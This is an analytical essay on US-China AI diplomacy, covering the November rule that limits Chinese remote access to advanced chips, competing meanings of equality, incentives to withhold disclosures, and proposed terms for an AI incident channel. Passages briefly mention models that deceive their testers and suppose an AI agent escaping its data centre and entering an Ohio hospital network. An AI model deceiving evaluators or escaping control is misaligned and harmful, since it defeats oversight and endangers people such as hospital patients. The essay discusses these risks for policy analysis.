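Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them over the internet, for example from a data centre in Malaysia. Under the rule of 16 November, suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

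BIS measures that amount in "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. The limit is 12 million.

- One H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800
- H200s needed to reach the limit: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The limit for Nvidia's more advanced chips is about 330, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips with roughly the H200's peak speed. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips under the limit to run a service or train a small model, but it could not rent a cluster as large as DeepSeek's.

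Suppliers also need licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the final user is an American-owned company that meets reporting rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for approved buyers. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to comply.

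Washington argues that the controls should treat renting a chip and owning one alike because both are equally useful for training a model. Guo called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists".

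The American reasoning is sound up to a point, because a model trained on rented chips works as well as one trained on purchased chips. The objection to long-arm jurisdiction also has some legal basis. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill to change that. The House passed the bill in January, but BIS then acted without a new law.

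Both Chinese ministries said the rule broke understandings between the leaders. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying critical minerals to the United States. American officials had already complained that too few rare earth magnets were arriving, so each side could claim that the other had broken the bargain first, though neither could point to a published text.

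The rule's effect depends heavily on enforcement. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. The rule relies on data centres to find out who really owns their customers, and a company willing to smuggle chips may also be willing to rent through a shell company.

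### Four meanings of "equal"

Chinese officials and scholars use the idea of equality for at least four different things, and the September texts satisfy only one of them.

| Meaning | What it would require | The September texts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal status at the table | Matching ranks, a shared agenda, neither side chairing the other | Largely met |
| Equal duties to disclose | The same event obliges either side to tell the other the same facts | No duty on either side |
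| Equal say over global rules | Neither writes rules that the other must follow | Not covered |
| Equal access to technology | Chinese users can buy or rent what others can | Not covered |

Equal status was the easiest part of China's demand to grant. A cabinet secretary and a vice premier lead the talks, the two texts nearly match, and each government uses its own name for the subject. China's Commerce Ministry said the trade round that included the first session followed the principle of "mutual respect", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

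Equal duties to disclose would be hard to apply fairly even if both governments wanted them, because each government can see different things inside its own companies. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, writes in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of AI services offered to the public. Zhao adds that China's newer safety framework also names dangers such as models that deceive their testers, but it is only guidance, and no outside evaluator has a right to follow a model's training. In the United States, Anthropic's chief executive has proposed such evaluators, but no law requires them.

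If each government had to share everything it knows, the two countries would report different things. The Chinese government could know more about training data, and the US government more about dangerous abilities, because companies voluntarily submit unreleased models for American tests. A duty to report specific events, such as an AI agent entering a foreign network, would be easier to apply equally.

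Chen says equal access is what China "truly cares about", but it is the least likely of the four. Greer had said the September talks on the AI mechanism did not cover export controls. Equal access would also require concessions from Beijing if it applied to both countries. China's internet controls block ChatGPT, and the Heritage Foundation lists other Chinese restrictions, including a ban on some products from the American chipmaker Micron and the blocking of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China.

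### Washington's case for keeping its advantage

American officials see no contradiction between talking to China and restricting it. The Straits Times reported that Bessent regards America's lead in AI as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In one version of this argument, China agreed to talk because of that lead.

Some evidence supports this. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials quietly explored an emergency channel before Trump's May visit because Mythos, the American model, had alarmed both governments. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, told the newspaper that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair".

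The United States was also ahead in 2024, but its lead did not produce a useful conversation in Geneva. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. By May 2026, though, a specific American model, Mythos, could break into Chinese networks. Mythos also changed minds in Washington. Sullivan said he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they had not seemed "particularly interested" until that spring.

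Chinese commentators argue the opposite, that Washington sought talks because China was catching up. Asia Times reports that some cite the partnerships China formed at a conference in Shanghai in July. The presidents had reached their agreement in May, so those partnerships can't explain it, although the general progress of Chinese models might have contributed.

The United States has refused to trade export controls for safety promises, for the practical reason that China could withdraw a promise after its companies had already used the chips to train models, which could not be undone. The Heritage Foundation praised the May summit partly because Washington had obtained Chinese commitments without making concessions on security.

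In practice, however, Washington has bargained over chips, or has at least let Beijing think so. The January rule on the H200 followed Trump's announcement that he would allow sales to China, and under the tacit bargain over minerals, Washington could hold off on future restrictions in return for supplies. Beijing has reason to conclude that the United States will negotiate over chips when it wants something badly enough. American officials' actual objection is to discussing chips as a safety issue.

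They also fear that Beijing will use safety talks to seek relief from the controls. Events in Geneva support this fear. The Los Angeles Times describes an older pattern in which China asks for concessions by saying it is behind. Liu saw a similar risk in the new Board of Investment, where Beijing might offer purchases in exchange for looser restrictions.

The public record of 2026 gives less support to this fear. China's ministries objected to the November rule in their own statements, and no published account shows Beijing making the incident channel conditional on chips. Three days after the rule, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety. Chinese negotiators may have raised chips in private, which would have been easy because their US counterparts also handle trade.

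### Why a restricted country might stay silent

Sullivan said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The argument is that safety cooperation requires each side to reveal where its systems fail, and a government trying to slow the other's progress can use that information to decide what to restrict next. The restricted side therefore loses more than it gains by being honest, even if both would benefit from preventing accidents.

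Suppose that, after the November rule's 90 days have passed, a Chinese company is training a model on 1,000 H200s rented in Malaysia. Those chips add up to about 15.8 million on the American scale, well over the limit. One of the company's agents then escapes and enters a hospital network in Ohio. A fully honest notice from China would have to name the data centre where the agent was running. If the data centre had no licence, the Commerce Department could use the notice to find an illegal rental, and the company could lose its computers because its government had reported the escape honestly.

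American remarks have not helped the case for disclosure. Chow reported a comment by Jeannette Chu about exploiting the other side's vulnerabilities. Chu was a former official, but a Chinese security officer could still quote her in any argument against disclosure.

Still, Chinese companies reveal a good deal. Remler noted that leaders of China's top AI laboratories had spoken openly about their shortage of computing power, and some had said they might never catch up. Outsiders can examine China's open-weight models for weaknesses without permission. Beijing agreed to an incident channel in September, after four years of American chip controls. So the argument explains why China might withhold particular facts, such as the location of its computers, better than it explains a refusal to hold any talks.

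American companies also have reasons to stay quiet, but the most persuasive part of the Chinese case is that an American notice wouldn't help China cut off the company's chip supply.

### China's programme for global rules

China pursues an equal say mainly outside the bilateral talks. Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It called for every country to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups.

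In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, and each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. The resolutions are not binding, but they are probably the best example so far of the two governments treating each other as equals on AI rules.

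In July 2025 Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. A year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. China's offer of training, open models and a seat in the discussion is attractive to governments with few AI experts or computers of their own, and American policy has put less emphasis on offering these.

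Critics suspect that China wants to write the rules itself. A host country can influence an organisation's staff, agenda and early technical standards, and countries that adopt Chinese standards may find it easier to buy Chinese products. China's domestic rules also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so some governments would worry about its definition of safe content. A *Global Times* commentary in July gave the critics some support by saying that China would earn "the standing it deserves" in shaping AI's norms, rules and standards of access. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, but its commentaries are not Foreign Ministry statements.

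China says the UN should have the central role, yet it has proposed a separate organisation on its own territory. Chinese officials could argue that the new body would support the UN's work, and it might. Its charter and voting rules would show to what extent other members could outvote China.

The American alternative is no more neutral. In May Bessent wanted to spread protocols based on "US values" around the world, and by November the United States had reportedly signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. China's Foreign Ministry warned in response against "exclusive groupings", Global Times reported. Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China is therefore asking for a larger part in making global rules that he opposes altogether.

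The meaning of "equal say" also depends on the forum. In the General Assembly every country has one vote, and China can often gather more support there than the United States. In bilateral talks, an equal say would mean that two countries settle matters for everyone else. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua denies that cooperation is meant to create such a "G2", and Liu thinks Beijing wants the status of Washington's main counterpart without the duties of running the world order. China's partners in the Global South might object if the bilateral dialogue started to produce rules for them.

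### Can safety talks survive the chip dispute?

US–China contacts continued in the week of the November rule, which is somewhat encouraging. The two countries' navies and air forces met in Shanghai as scheduled from 18 to 20 November to review the safety of their encounters, according to Global Times. Xi also kept his meeting with Trump. He gave Trump a rare airport welcome and said that disagreements should be "managed constructively", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

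Xi had reasons for restraint. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the newspaper that Beijing believed the new curbs resulted from divisions within the Trump administration and wanted to keep the president on its side. Rush Doshi, who formerly worked on China at the White House, attributed the rule to a scandal over the former head of Nvidia and a woman whom American authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. If Chinese leaders also thought the rule came from domestic politics, they could try to negotiate its removal. They might react differently to a restriction that Trump announced himself.

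The AI dialogue is more exposed than the naval talks because Bessent was also behind the November rule, which China called coercion. He leads the AI dialogue, which is supposed to build trust with China. BIS's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, according to WilmerHale, and Global Times cited a Politico report that Bessent had pushed it through. UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next AI session. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until the same day, so He Lifeng had to consider both issues at once.

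Separating chip controls from talks on AI security is also hard to defend in principle. The stated purpose of the November rule is to stop foreign actors from using American computing power "to threaten U.S. national security". Washington therefore treats chip controls as security policy when it imposes them, but says they are off the agenda when China wants to discuss AI security. Beijing can be similarly selective, calling distillation a commercial matter and chips a question of fair treatment.

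A partial separation is still possible if the officials divide the work by task. Engineers can exchange warnings about an escaped agent without discussing licences, just as naval officers can discuss a near miss without settling who owns an island. The policy dialogue between Bessent and He will be much harder to keep separate. China has previously suspended cooperation on unrelated issues because of disputes over Taiwan, and the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, more than five weeks before the deadline for the foreign data centres.

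### A minimum that both could accept

An arrangement could be reciprocal without giving China chips or giving either country a veto over global rules. At a minimum it would contain these terms:

- Each government names one office of equal standing, with technical staff who may reply without waiting for a political decision.
- The same event requires the same notice within the same time, whether the model is open or closed and whichever country it came from.
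- The notice describes the system affected, the time, what the agent did, and how to stop it. It leaves out the type of chips and where they are, unless the victim needs the location to stop the agent.
- The receiving government does not use a notice to enforce export controls or to support a distillation claim.
- Chips and distillation both stay in the trade talks.
- A new trade restriction, from either side, does not suspend the channel.

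If the dialogue excluded both distillation and chips, each country would give up a chance to complain, the United States about distillation and China about chips. Neither could then say that only its own grievance had been left out.

The fourth term would be the hardest for Washington. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as a way to close "dangerous export control loopholes", and Congress would dislike a promise to ignore evidence of such a loophole. Officials also can't forget a location once they have read it. The notice should therefore contain as little as possible, so that the promise matters only in the few cases where the victim needs to know where an agent is running.

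These terms would leave the larger inequality in place, and Beijing might object to that. American companies could still buy the best chips, while Chinese companies could not even rent many of them. But China accepted the September texts under the same conditions, and its own hospitals and power companies would receive the warnings.
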